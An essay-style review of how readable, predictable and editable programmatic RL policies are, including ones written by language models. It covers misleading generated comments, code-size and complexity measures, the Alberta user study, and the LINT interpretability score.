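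The evidence that names help people change code is weaker. *Meaningful Identifier Names* (2017) found no significant difference in how well people could modify functions when only the variable names differed. A bug-fixing study by Scanniello and colleagues, reviewed in Al Madi (2022), compared full words with abbreviations and also found no significant difference. Better names may therefore make a policy program easier to read without making it easier to edit.

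Short names can be meaningful. A survey in *Meaningful Identifier Names* found that people strongly associate certain letters with certain types and meanings. A reader who knows some physics will probably understand `theta` as an angle, but can't tell from the name `s[4]` what the value represents.

*Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?* (2021) found that naming intermediate results helped more in functions that were harder to understand without the names. One function hardly benefited. Its added variable, `isGreater`, held a simple comparison that the next line used. In the Lunar Lander program, naming the squared-speed term, for example as `braking_distance`, would probably help more than splitting up the simple comparisons at the end.

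### How a fluent comment misleads

A comment gives readers an explanation before they have worked out the code, and if the explanation is plausible, they may not check it. This makes the error in the CartPole override easy to miss. A safety rule should strongly correct a falling pole, so the comment is plausible, but the code has an error in the sign of a product. Without the comment, a reader would have to work out what the block is for, and might find the error by trying a pole leaning left.

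Avidan and Feitelson's two mistaken readers show that a wrong first impression from names can persist after someone reads the code. Their experiment did not test comments, but comments could plausibly have the same effect, since a comment can state a wrong explanation outright. Experienced readers may be less likely to be misled by comments. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) cites an observational study in which experienced developers preferred to rely on variable names rather than comments. The Lunar Lander program, however, has few informative names.

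*Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes measuring how deceptive a piece of code is by comparing how well readers think they understand it with how well they actually do. The students who praised the comments in MLES programs reported only how well they thought they understood the programs.

### Checking comments against the code

Proponents of policy programs can correctly reply that many comments can be checked. A tester can give the Lunar Lander program a state in which the angle term is 0.2, see that it returns action 1, and compare this with the docstring. Standard tools for finding unused variables would flag the two extra masks in the Car Racing program. To check "gradual increase", a tester can call the program twice with the same image and speed and see whether the throttle rises.

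CartPole allows an even simpler test, because left and right are interchangeable. If a tester reverses the sign of every reading and the direction of the previous action, the program should push the other way. In the example above, the pole falls left and the program pushes right, but it also pushes right in the mirror image. This test finds the error without anyone reading the code, as long as the tested states include some with a large tilt.

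Readers need the parent program to understand comments such as "slightly tighter", so a listing published without it isn't enough. The MLES repository includes a script that traces a policy's ancestors through the search logs, and someone with those logs could use it to compare the policy with its parent.

A second language model could compare each comment with its line of code, but a fluent comment might mislead the model too. It would be safer to remove the comments, ask the model to describe what each line does, and compare its descriptions with the original comments. The model could still repeat a common confusion, such as which engine is the left one. MLES has no step that checks comments, and its evaluation measures only how the policies behave, so its results cannot show how many false comments a second model would catch.

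*REFLEX* (2026) divides the work between two models, a Critic and an Actor. The Critic writes a structured diagnosis based on evidence of the policy's behaviour, and the Actor uses it to revise the code. The paper argues that when a single call does both jobs, it is hard to see why the model made a change. With a separate diagnosis, a reader can look up the intended reason for a revision instead of guessing it from a comment. The diagnosis can still be wrong, and the Actor can still write code that does not follow it, just as the CartPole override does not do what its comment describes.

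## How long and how branched do generated policies become?

A reader who can't rely on the comments has to work through the code, and the effort depends partly on how much code there is and how often it branches. The simplest measure of size is lines of code, usually without blank lines and comments. Nesting depth is the largest number of conditions and loops around any single line. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a program. If a diagram shows the program as steps and arrows, with one start and one end, the complexity is

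number of arrows − number of steps + 2.

In simple code, this equals the number of decisions plus one. Every "if" and every loop is a decision, and "else" adds nothing.

The CartPole seed program has four steps: compute and test the signal, push right, push left, and end. Two arrows leave the test and two lead to the end, so the complexity is 4 arrows − 4 steps + 2 = 2, as expected for a program with one decision.

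The safety override in the evolved CartPole program has two "if" statements, one inside the other, so its nesting depth is 2 and its complexity is 3. The outer condition uses "and" to test that the pole is both tilted and moving fast. Some tools count each "and" or "or" as another decision, since the program could equally make the two tests one after the other, and would report a complexity of 4.

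The evolved Lunar Lander program makes four decisions. One checks whether a leg is on the ground, and the other three choose an engine. Its complexity is 5, or 6 counting the "and" in the main engine's test. The limits on the target angle add no decisions if a ready-made function such as `clip` applies them, but they would add two if written as "if" statements.

### Sizes of published policies

Few papers on policy programs report how long or branched the programs are. *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis) gives counts for policies in Karel and MicroRTS. The Karel programs came from hill climbing and the MicroRTS programs from a self-play search, neither of which used a language model.

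Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, had coding agents write controllers for 13 simulated fluid flows, for example to reduce the drag on a cylinder. They print 12 of the controllers as pseudocode. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, had coding agents compete against 1,920 archived human programs in 12 games from an annual programming contest at Tsinghua University.

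Bashir and colleagues reported the line counts for Karel and MicroRTS in the table. The other figures come from counting the printed code without comments, except for the Dorado figure, which is the highest line number in the published excerpts. Complexity includes loops and choices made within a line, but not "and" or "or".

| Policy | Method | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
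| CartPole seed program | Supplied by researchers | 5 | 2 | 2025 |
| CartPole, DiPRL | Gradient-based training | 4 | 2 | May 2026 |
| Factory scheduling, printed example | Local search and optimiser | 6 | 3 | May 2026 |
| Lunar Lander, MLES | Evolutionary search | 15 | 5 | 2025 |
| Karel, five tasks | Hill climbing | 5–14 | 2–6 | undated |
| MicroRTS, two policies | Self-play search | 11 each | 5 each | undated |
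| Fluid flows, 12 controllers | Coding agent | 6–16 | 1–4 | July 2026 |
| Dorado (strategy game), version from mid-run | Coding agent | at least 477 | unpublished | October 2026 |

The flow controllers are short partly because Garnier and colleagues asked for a "compact executable controller" in their protocol. They also ruled out neural networks, and they note that coding agents could write much larger software. Even with these limits, the best programs matched or beat the best neural policy on 10 of the 13 tasks.

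Pseudocode also makes a controller look smaller than it is. The controller that steers jets on a cylinder is six lines long, but one line multiplies the sensor readings by a "learned vector" with one weight per reading, and the listing omits the weights. Two other controllers are short because they ignore the sensors. The one for mixing a fluid applies action 1 for four steps, then action 2 for four steps, and so on. A reader can predict every action of a 100-step run from the code alone, which is rare among policy programs.

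### How a coding agent's policy grew

In *Dorado*, two players recruit heroes, mine gold and try to destroy each other's base. The language model GLM-5.3 developed a policy for it in C++. Over 16 evaluations against a pool of 323 human programs, the policy rose from rank 41 to rank 2. Yang and colleagues print excerpts from eight of the revisions that set a new best score. These are some of the changes:

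- Attack only if the enemy base has fewer than 1,800 hit points and the player has at least four heroes.
- Send every living hero to defend against a serious threat, instead of two.
- Treat recent damage to the base as a serious threat.
- Leave dead miners out of the count of heroes at each mine.
- Counterattack with one hero, but only after sustained aggression near the base.

Most of these changes add a special case or refine an earlier one, but the file did not grow at every step. In one revision, a changed line moved from position 477 to 472, so the agent must have removed more code above it than it added there.

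The agent also dropped changes that lost matches. A roster of four heroes took the policy down to rank 46, and unconditional use of an ability called Sacrifice took it to rank 43. After these attempts, the agent went back to its best version. This kind of selection removes harmful code but not code that does nothing.

Several of the additions barely change the cyclomatic complexity. The attack rule joins three tests with "and" and stores the result in a variable, and the rule for defenders picks a number within a single expression. A tool that counts only "if" statements and loops would miss both. The counterattack rule also uses a counter of how many rounds the aggression has lasted, so a reader has to know what happened earlier in the match, which none of the three measures takes into account.

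Humans may have written some of the code counted in these lengths. The agent's workspace contained the source code of one human entry, ranked 40th, and Yang and colleagues mention that some models kept starter code in their final policies.

The agent also maintains more than the policy. Jiayi Weng's post *Learning Beyond Gradients* (May 2026) calls this way of working heuristic learning. Yang and colleagues summarise it as accumulating experience in software, so the agent revises tests, configuration and stored notes along with the policy. To find the code that makes decisions in the 84 final policies (seven models in 12 games), they filtered out copies of the game's development kit, old versions, backups, debugging files and tests. A person who wants to correct one of these agents would first have to work out which files determine its decisions.

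Most of the remaining code was hand-written logic, with if-then rules and hand-weighted scoring making up 79 per cent of the decision code on average. Graph search, such as finding the shortest path through a maze, made up another 13 per cent. Code that looks ahead by simulating future moves exceeded 10 per cent in only seven of the 84 policies. Policies with a smaller share of if-then rules tended to be stronger, but the link was weak (a mean rank correlation of 0.35) and varied between games. The classification was automatic and relied partly on names and comments.

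Complicated games also need more code. Yang and colleagues rewrote each game's rules in a common formal language and counted them. *Pacman*, their simplest game, has 219 rules and *AntWar2* has 1,008. For comparison, chess has 238. A policy for *AntWar2* has to respect far more rules than one for CartPole, so part of the difference in length between the studies comes from the tasks.

### Why programs grow

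Even on a simple task, a search can make a program much longer than necessary. The CartPole seed program that Hu and colleagues gave MLES has two weights and one decision. The best evolved program has five gains, a prediction step and safety overrides. The override that fails when the pole falls to the left contains two decisions. Those two decisions and the final choice between left and right give the program a complexity of at least 4, or 5 counting "and", before any other rules are included.

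Both the evolved program and the DiPRL program reach the maximum of 500, but the DiPRL program uses only five numbers and one decision. The comparison is imperfect because only the MLES test used deliberately difficult starts. Still, it suggests that the seed program lacked the cart's position and velocity, and that a longer weighted sum could have included them without new branches.

MLES does not favor shorter programs. It ranks programs only by how well they perform, so adding or deleting a rule that never runs does not change a program's rank. None of its four prompt types includes an instruction to shorten a program. When the model has to fix an observed weakness, the easiest fix to write is often another "if". Researchers in genetic programming, an older form of program search, call this kind of growth bloat.

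Policies do not always grow. On Lunar Lander, the same system kept the seed program's four decisions and changed mainly the numbers. When Garnier and colleagues moved a controller for a falling liquid film from five jets to ten, the agent changed four constants but not the structure. One of these constants, the delay between sensing a wave and acting on it, fell from 11 steps to 8. After about 500 further runs, the adapted controller beat the best neural policy.

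### Leftover code in finished policies

Unusually, Garnier and colleagues include a simplification step, in which the agent checks the score without parts of a controller and drops those that are unnecessary. They report the effect of removing each part of the nine-line controller for turbulent flow in a channel. Removing the step that rescales the wall measurements cut the score to between 0.02 and 0.05, and removing the term for speed along the wall cut it to between 0.10 and 0.16. This is good evidence that the controller contains little unnecessary code.

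Some of the other printed controllers contain leftover code. The one that rotates a cylinder adds up its error over time, then multiplies the total by a gain of zero. A controller for jets at a higher flow speed computes the second derivative of lift but never uses it. These may be parts of a more general template that the search switched off. They don't affect the flow, but a reader has to trace each one to find that out.

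The clearest case is the controller for the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour. The task is to keep the variable x below zero. With the constants filled in and shorter names, the controller chooses an action like this:

```
if x > -6.08:
    action = 2        # "recovery"
else if x + 0.773*x_speed > -5.83:
    action = 0        # "guard"
else:
    action = 2        # "cruise"
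```

The listing gives "recovery" and "cruise" separate names, although they are the same action. The code could therefore be:

```
if x <= -6.08 and x + 0.773*x_speed > -5.83:
    action = 0
else:
    action = 2
```

The shorter version makes it clear that action 0 is an exception for when x is well below zero but rising quickly. The usual measure of complexity falls from 3 to 2, but it stays at 3 if the measure also counts "and".

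Searches without a language model also produce redundant code. The Karel program for FourCorners, a task in which the robot must put a marker in each corner of a grid, starts with "if the left is clear", immediately followed by "while the left is clear". The "if" is unnecessary because the loop would not start if the left were blocked.

### What it would cost to keep programs short

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty for length from the score. Suppose the Lunar Lander search subtracted 0.001 per line. A five-line rule would then have to raise the score by more than 0.005 to be kept. That is about the standard error Hu and colleagues report for their average score over five runs. The penalty would remove rules that never run, but it would also remove a working safety override for a rare emergency that the five training landings did not include.

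A milder option is to prefer the shorter program only when two programs earn the same return. This does not lower return on the training runs, and it would affect many choices on CartPole, where many programs could reach the maximum of 500. It would still favor dropping a rule for emergencies that never occur in training, so the training runs would need to include those emergencies.

Other methods limit size from the start. The factory-scheduling programs in *Scheduling That Speaks* can be at most four levels deep. Limiting the inputs may help too. When Garnier and colleagues gave an agent measurements from the whole simulated flow around a cylinder instead of the usual sensors, its best controller scored −0.333, compared with −0.124 for the original. The agent tried several extra quantities, such as pressure gradients, but none consistently passed the final checks.

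It remains unclear how much shortening a policy reduces its return. Garnier and colleagues do not report how many branches their simplification step removed or how the score changed overall. Running the same search with several penalties and plotting return against length could settle this.

A penalty on lines can also lead to programs that are short but unreadable. Bashir and colleagues include winners of a contest for obfuscated code in the programming language C. One winner sorts the letters of a text in 4 lines, while an ordinary version takes 16. A search penalized for lines could similarly pack several tests into one expression. Counting every operation, name and number would avoid this problem, and Yang and colleagues use such a count to compare the rules of their games. This count does not change when someone renames a variable or rearranges the lines.

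### Do size measures track understanding?

Bashir and colleagues argue that no simple structural count reliably measures how interpretable a program is. They cite *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2021), in which Scalabrino and colleagues found no effective metric for how understandable ordinary software is. That study concerns code that people wrote for other people to read, where the main obstacle can be an unfamiliar library or missing documentation. Policy programs present different obstacles, so Bashir and colleagues compared the counts with readers' ratings of each program, from 1 (least interpretable) to 5 (most interpretable).

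The complexity figures below are counts taken from the printed programs. The padded versions of the MicroRTS policies contain extra code meant to leave their behaviour unchanged.

| Program | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karel, StairClimber | 5 | 2 | 4.25 |
| Karel, Maze | 7 | 4 | 4.03 |
| Karel, TopOff | 14 | 5 | 3.09 |
| Karel, FourCorners | 12 | 5 | 2.94 |
| Karel, Seeder | 13 | 6 | 2.53 |
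| MicroRTS, policy 1 | 11 | 5 | 3.90 |
| MicroRTS, policy 2 | 11 | 5 | 3.90 |
| MicroRTS, policy 1 padded | 23 | 12 | 3.40 |
| MicroRTS, policy 2 padded | 23 | 12 | 3.19 |

The row for Seeder differs from the one Bashir and colleagues publish. They list 12 lines, two loops and two conditionals, the same as for FourCorners, but the program they print has 13 lines, five loops and no conditionals. The published row looks like a copying error.

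Bashir and colleagues base their case against line counts on the C programs. In the two games, longer programs received lower ratings, but among the C programs the longer ones were clearer. However, nobody rated the C programs. Bashir and colleagues assigned 1 to the ordinary versions and 0 to the contest winners. This assumption is reasonable, but the contest winners are a special case because their programmers made them unreadable on purpose. The reversal is a good reason not to make length a search target, but it is weaker evidence that length is uninformative about the readability of policies from a search that ignores length.

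Among the five Karel programs, cyclomatic complexity matches readers' difficulty ratings better than line count does. It ranks the programs in the same order as the readers did, except that it ties TopOff and FourCorners, whose ratings did not differ significantly. TopOff is the longest program but only the third hardest by rating, perhaps because many of its lines are simple moves. Bashir and colleagues did not test cyclomatic complexity, and five programs are far too few to validate it.

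Higher complexity does not always go with lower ratings when the comparison crosses languages. The padded MicroRTS policies are twice as complex as those for Seeder, a Karel task, yet readers rated them clearly higher. A MicroRTS loop goes through the player's units one by one, whereas a Karel loop may run until the robot meets a wall or a marker, so the reader has to trace the robot's route. The two groups of readers also came from different universities, which could account for some of the gap.

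The padded policies provide the best evidence that length itself matters, because each has an original to compare it with. The extra code lowered the ratings by about 0.5 and 0.7 points, and both drops were statistically significant. Readers did not get significantly worse at picking out a video of the policy in action, so the effect on understanding is less certain. But unused branches do make a program seem harder to read, which is a reason to remove them even though they do not affect the return.

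Neither lines nor branches would reveal that a program is a neural network in disguise. Bashir and colleagues point out that a network is also a program, in a language for adding layers and nodes. The policy part of the PPO network that Hu and colleagues trained for Lunar Lander would take three lines:

```
h1 = relu(W1*readings + b1)
h2 = relu(W2*h1 + b2)
action = position of the largest value in W3*h2 + b3
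```

By line count and complexity, the network is simpler than the evolved program. It has 3 lines and a complexity of 1, while the program has 15 lines and a complexity of 5. But the network's weight tables hold 269,316 numbers, while the program has 14 tuned constants. Each of the network's 1,024 ReLU units is also a branch that the complexity score doesn't count. A fair measure of a policy's size therefore has to include its constants.

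A description of a policy's length and branching should also include how it uses past states and actions. The five-jet controller for the falling film has 14 lines of pseudocode and a complexity of 3, but each action depends on the shape of the wave 11 steps earlier. The controller then blends 16 per cent of the new command with 84 per cent of the previous action, so a jet takes 14 steps to move 90 per cent of the way to a new setting. Although the program is short, a reader cannot work out what the jets will do next from the current sensor readings alone.

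## Can people predict what a policy program will do?

In *LINT*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, Bashir (2024) calls a program interpretable when people understand it well enough to anticipate its behaviour under various conditions. Testing this requires giving people the program, asking them what it will do and checking their answers, not just having them rate its readability.

Bashir and colleagues did this in the study that produced their readability ratings, and none of the programs were written by a language model. They describe the study as the first systematic evaluation of how interpretable policy programs are, and Bashir lists it online as under review.

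### The Alberta study

Bashir and colleagues recruited 60 people for MicroRTS through the mailing list of one computing science department, and 33 for Karel through that of another department in a different country. The average age in both groups was between 23 and 24. On a scale of programming experience from 1 (beginner) to 4 (expert), the MicroRTS group rated themselves at 1.78 on average and the Karel group at 2.68.

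All participants read a tutorial on the game and its language, then answered review questions. The MicroRTS group also saw an example program with an explanation, because that language differs from the ones most programmers know. Participants then saw the programs in random order. For each program, they rated how interpretable it was from 1 to 5, then watched several videos of agents and chose the one that best matched the program.

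The easiest program was the one for StairClimber, a task in which the robot has to reach a marker on a staircase:

```
while there is no marker here:
    turn left
    move
    turn right
    move
```

A robot facing right goes up one step each time it completes the loop. Three quarters of the readers picked the right video.

Bashir and colleagues do not report how many videos each question offered, which makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. Blind guessing gives 50 per cent with two videos and 25 per cent with four. Suppose a share k of the readers know the answer and the rest guess among m videos. The accuracy p is then k + (1 − k)/m, which rearranges to

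k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

The last two columns of the table apply this formula to the published accuracy.

| Program | Mean rating | Chose the right video | Knew the answer, if 2 videos | Knew the answer, if 4 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karel, StairClimber | 4.25 | 75% | 50% | 67% |
| Karel, Maze | 4.03 | 69% | 38% | 58% |
| Karel, Seeder | 2.53 | 66% | 31% | 54% |
| Karel, FourCorners | 2.94 | 56% | 13% | 42% |
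| Karel, TopOff | 3.09 | 31% | below chance | 8% |
| MicroRTS, policy 1 | 3.90 | 56% | 11% | 41% |
| MicroRTS, policy 2 | 3.90 | 59% | 17% | 45% |
| MicroRTS, policy 1 padded | 3.40 | 49% | below chance | 32% |
| MicroRTS, policy 2 padded | 3.19 | 40% | below chance | 20% |

If there were four videos, readers did clearly better than chance on most of the programs, though fewer than half of them knew what either MicroRTS policy would do. If there were two, the MicroRTS results are hard to tell apart from guessing. These estimates of how many readers knew what a policy would do are also too high, because a reader who can rule out one or two videos will guess right more often than the formula assumes.

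The paper has some smaller inconsistencies. The scores fit 32 answers per Karel program and 63 per MicroRTS program, not the 33 and 60 it reports. The intervals around the accuracy figures are labelled 95 per cent but are about as wide as 90 per cent intervals should be. With 32 answers, the 95 per cent interval for accuracy on StairClimber is roughly 60 to 90 per cent.

### Why readers failed on TopOff

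In TopOff, markers lie along the bottom row of an empty grid, and the robot has to put a second marker on top of each. Readers did significantly worse on this program than on any other Karel program. In plain words, it is:

```
move
repeat 10 times:
    if there is a marker here:
        while the right is clear:
            move, move
        put down a marker
        while the left is not clear:
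            turn left, move, turn left, move, turn right
    move
```

The robot starts in the bottom-left corner and must face along the row for the program to work. It then has a wall on its right and open cells on its left, so neither inner loop ever runs. The robot just walks along the row and adds a marker wherever it finds one.

A reader who doesn't picture the wall has to work out two loops that look important, one with five moves and turns. This may explain the low score, although the paper does not report why people chose the wrong videos. The same program could behave quite differently in the middle of the grid, where the space to the right is clear.

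MicroRTS policy 2 shows that a reader can also be stuck on the meaning of one command:

```
for each unit:
    train(Heavy, EnemyDir, 6)
    train(Light, EnemyDir, 4)
    build(Barracks, Down, 3)
    idle()
    train(Worker, Left, 3)
for each unit:
    for each unit:
        harvest(15)
    for each unit:
        moveToUnit(Enemy, Weakest)
```

The game skips any command that does not apply to a unit, and a unit can receive only one action per step. Bashir and colleagues define `idle` in their prompt for language models as an order to stay idle and attack any enemy that comes within range. If this definition is literal, every worker either builds a barracks or idles during the first loop, so no worker ever harvests. If `idle` takes effect only when an enemy is already in range, the workers go on to gather resources as usual.

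The second interpretation is more likely, because a policy that never harvests would be unlikely to win a self-play search. The paper's formal grammar also has no `idle` command but has an `attackIfInRange` command. But a reader can't tell from the program alone which interpretation is right, and the two lead to very different matches.

### Felt and tested understanding

Readers' ratings matched their accuracy for the two easiest Karel programs but not for the other three. Readers rated TopOff the easiest of those three, followed by FourCorners and then Seeder, but they were most accurate on Seeder and least accurate on TopOff. Some participants said they could easily rule out certain videos for Seeder, which probably raised accuracy on that program. The video question is therefore also an imperfect test of understanding, and the mismatch doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong.

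The two original MicroRTS policies illustrate the gap better. Readers gave both an average of 3.90 out of 5, close to the rating for Maze, but chose the right video only 57 per cent of the time. These are group averages, so we can't tell whether the same readers gave high ratings and chose the wrong videos.

The padded MicroRTS policies got significantly lower ratings, but answers about them were not significantly less accurate. The study was too small to show whether padding affects understanding. For policy 2, the number of right answers fell from 37 to 25 out of 63, which would be a large effect if it were real. A researcher needs about 160 independent answers for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 55 and 70 per cent accuracy.

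The student review of the MLES programs by Hu and colleagues reported no prediction task, so it shows only whether students felt they understood the programs. The 20 students said they understood the Python code, and they may well have, but their answers cannot show whether they followed the code or only found the comments convincing. The MicroRTS readers also thought their programs were fairly interpretable, yet many of them could not recognise the programs' behaviour.

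Telling people how well they did on the questions before they rate anything can make their ratings more informative. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) did this in a study with 20 participants, who answered questions about summaries of how several agents divide up their tasks and earned a bonus for right answers. Their ratings therefore take into account whether the summaries helped.

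### LINT, an automatic substitute for readers

User studies are slow and expensive, so Bashir and colleagues designed a score called LINT that replaces the readers with language models. It works like this:

1. A model called the explainer receives the program and a description of its language, and describes the behaviour in everyday words. The prompt forbids programming jargon and line-by-line instructions.
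2. A second model, the verifier, checks that the description follows these rules. If it doesn't, the explainer writes another.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, receives only the description and the rules of the language, and writes a program from them.
4. A script compares the original program π with the rebuilt program π′.

The main comparison is the share of states in which the two programs choose the same action:

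B(π, π′) = (states where π and π′ agree) / (all states tested).

The states are those the original program passes through when it runs. If the programs agree in 90 of 120 states, B is 0.75. Language models give different answers each time, so LINT is an average over several runs. All the models were GPT-4.

For the Karel program that solves Maze, the explainer described a robot that turns right whenever the way is clear, otherwise turns left until it can go forward, and stops at a marker. The reconstructor's program arranged the tests differently but behaved the same way. Other attempts were less successful, and the average for Maze was 0.626.

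The rule against line-by-line instructions is needed because the explainer could otherwise dictate any program, even a neural network with all its weights, and the reconstructor could copy it down. Bashir and colleagues warn against using LINT as the target of a search, because the search might find programs whose descriptions convey the code in ways the verifier doesn't detect.

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) introduced the score in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, but did not test it with human readers. They tested it on ordinary and deliberately obscure programs, assuming that the obscure ones were less interpretable, and wrote that user studies should still be the gold standard. Their version of the score used the best of five reconstructions, so a program could score highly after one successful attempt. The later version is stricter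 because it uses the average.

### How well LINT matches the readers

Bashir and colleagues used the user study to compare LINT with human answers. They also tried a simpler method, in which GPT-4 reads the programs and rates how interpretable each one is from 0 to 1. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Human measure | LINT | GPT-4's direct rating |
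|---|---|---|
| Ratings, Karel | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Ratings, MicroRTS | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Video accuracy, Karel | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Video accuracy, MicroRTS | 0.13 | −0.07 |

All four correlations for LINT are statistically significant. The direct ratings were useless and sometimes backwards. GPT-4 gave MicroRTS policy 1 a score of 0.39 and its padded version 0.64, and it rated Maze lowest of the five Karel programs, although human readers found only StairClimber easier than Maze. A newer model might do better, but these results are a good reason to require further evidence before accepting a model's opinion that a program is readable.

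LINT's correlations with accuracy look very weak partly because of how the comparison was designed. LINT gives each program one score, so it can't account for differences between people who read the same program. The published accuracy figures imply that even a perfect score for each program could not correlate with accuracy above about 0.31 in Karel or 0.15 in MicroRTS, and LINT comes fairly close to those limits.

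The small number of programs is a more serious weakness. The accuracy correlations for Karel treat 160 answers as separate data points, but those answers concern only five programs, and each person gave several of them. The four MicroRTS programs are two policies and their padded versions. In Karel, LINT mostly separates two easy programs (0.932 and 0.626) from three hard ones, which all score below 0.05. Of those three, TopOff has the highest LINT score, but readers were least accurate on it.

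The very low scores are also odd. Karel has five actions, so a program that chose among them at random would agree with the original about a fifth of the time, yet the score for FourCorners was 0.012. The rebuilt program may have stopped early or fallen out of step with the original. For example, an extra turn at the start could throw off every later comparison. Bashir and colleagues do not explain these scores, and it would be rash to conclude that the descriptions were almost completely wrong.

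MicroRTS has the opposite problem. The 2023 paper points out that many actions in a match are workers gathering resources, so two policies with different strategies can still agree most of the time. This may be why even the padded policies score about 0.7. LINT scores from different games are therefore not comparable.

LINT is probably most useful as a low-effort first filter. Within one game, researchers could use it to find programs that even a language model cannot describe properly. A high score is weaker evidence, because it shows that GPT-4 could describe the behaviour, but not that a person reading the code could predict it.

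### Programs, trees and text

*Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) compared a decision tree, a program and text descriptions as explanations of how a car chooses its actions. People predicted the car's actions most accurately with the tree, but they rated a modified version of the text as significantly more useful than either the tree or the program. They found the program harder to use than any other format.

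*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), an earlier report on what seems to be the same experiment, gives identical estimates and lists 231 participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They were probably a much broader group than the people the Alberta study recruited through two computing science departments. Participants found the text more useful than the program, but the difference was smaller for those with more computer science experience.

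The results add to the evidence that people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them predict. They also suggest that drawing short policy programs as trees would be an easy improvement when the programs contain only "if" statements, because a reader could follow a single path from the first test to the action. Trees would work less well for programs with loops or for the flow controllers that blend each new command with the previous one.

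In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained neural policies on games, including the Atari game Ms Pac-Man, then fitted decision trees and linear formulas to imitate those policies. Participants saw selected game states together with the fitted policy and had to work out which action it would take, a more demanding task than choosing a video.

This tests prediction directly, but the fitted policies use 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, rather than things a player would recognise, such as the distance to the nearest ghost. Someone can correctly follow a test on the seventh number without knowing what it measures, but still could not predict the next move by looking at the screen. The tree is also only a copy of the neural policy, so correctly predicting the tree's move gives the wrong answer for the original agent whenever the two disagree.

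### Why a video is easier to recognise than an action

People can choose the right video without fully understanding the program. If only one video shows a robot putting down markers, a reader who has noticed the `putMarker` command can choose it without reading further. A reader who knows the task can also pick the video in which the robot does something sensible, without reading the program.

The video also shows how the environment responds, which is the hardest part to work out, so the reader only has to recognise the result. Without a video, someone predicting a run must keep track of the robot's position and direction, or in CartPole the motion of the cart and pole.

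A single run also visits few states. The faulty safety override in the MLES CartPole program matters only when the pole is tilted and moving fast, which may never happen in a successful run, so a reader could identify the right video and still believe that the override works. An evaluator can test the reader's understanding of the override directly with a question about a new state, such as which way the program pushes in the earlier example of a pole falling to the left. A reader who trusts the comment will give the wrong answer.

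Some action questions, though, can be answered without understanding how the program behaves overall. Working out the CartPole seed program's next push, for example, takes only arithmetic. A good test therefore needs questions about both single actions and whole runs.

### A better test

An experimenter could start by choosing states in which a careful reader and a careless one would give different answers. For StairClimber, the experimenter could put the marker below the robot. The program climbs away from the marker, but someone who understands only the task's purpose will expect the robot to reach it. For the MLES Lunar Lander program, the experimenter could use the state worked out earlier, in which the craft is falling above the edge of the pad. Many people would probably expect the main engine to fire, but the program fires the left one.

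People should choose their predictions from a known list of actions, so that the chance level is clear. It is one in four for Lunar Lander and one in two for CartPole. The chance level can still be misleading if an agent strongly favours one action. In Qian and colleagues' Ms Pac-Man experiments, one of the neural policies chose the same action throughout its recorded run, so anyone who noticed could predict it perfectly without an explanation. People's accuracy should therefore be compared with the accuracy of always naming the most common action.

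Experimenters could ask readers to predict whole runs, for example whether the craft will land, where the robot will stop, or which rule will end up controlling the agent. Readers should also state how confident they are in each answer. If answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right 60 per cent of the time, the experimenter has directly measured the gap between how well readers think they understand the program and how well they can predict it, instead of inferring the gap from group averages.

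The most important addition is a comparison group that does not see the program. Bashir and colleagues report no such group, so we do not know how many people would have picked the right video from the task description alone. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) compared 37 people who received explanations of an agent's failures with 33 who did not.

Another group should watch recordings of a neural policy for the same task and predict its actions. Claims in favor of policy programs usually depend on comparing them with neural policies, but the Alberta study included none. It can show that some programs are easier to understand than others, but not that programs are easier to predict than neural networks.

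Any advantage that code has over a neural policy must come from what a reader can learn about many states at once, including states that nobody thought to try. To find the action for a single state, people can simply run either kind of policy, so they don't need to predict it by reading.

People's predictions must also be scored against what the agent actually does. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) asked people to choose an agent's next move "according to the explanation". This tests whether people can follow the explanation, and if it is wrong, those who follow it correctly will predict the wrong move. Generated comments could mislead readers in the same way, so it would be worth giving one group the Python code with its comments and another group the code without them.

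### What carries over to Python

The Alberta programs differ in many ways from the Python that language models write. They are 5 to 23 lines long, including the padded versions, and have no comments or variables named by a programmer. Their few numbers are mostly simple counts, such as how many workers to train. The readers had also just learned the language from a tutorial.

Some of these differences favour Python. A programmer already knows what Python's loops and conditions do, so a command like `idle` would cause less confusion, at least until the program calls a game-specific function. Good names and accurate comments could also help. The search left oddities in the study's programs, such as the inner loops in TopOff, that a language model might be less likely to write.

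Other differences make Python harder to predict than Karel. The MLES Lunar Lander program has 14 tuned constants that affect one another, and the rock-paper-scissors program keeps 32 running scores, while people reading Karel programs never had to multiply anything. A coding agent's policy can also run to hundreds of lines, far longer than any program the participants read. The accuracy figures of 31 to 75 per cent should therefore not be used as an estimate for generated Python, or as an upper or lower limit.

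Readers' need to understand the environment is more likely to carry over. Readers of TopOff needed to know where the walls were, and readers of a Python controller need to know how the craft or the pole will move. Neither Karel nor Python code provides that information. The gap between how well people feel they understand a policy and how well they do when tested probably carries over too, since it appeared with crowd workers and driving policies as well as in the Alberta study. Fluent comments in the code could widen that gap.

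There is no evidence yet about how well people predict the behavior of programs built from weighted sums, such as the DiPRL program for CartPole or the factory-scheduling policies. Bashir and colleagues did not test any such programs. They expect people with general programming experience to find them uninterpretable, though experts might be able to interpret small ones with few terms.

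## Can people correct a policy by editing its code?

To correct a policy program, a person has to notice a fault, find the lines that cause it, change them, and check that the change has not broken anything else. Being able to read the code helps mainly with finding and changing the lines.

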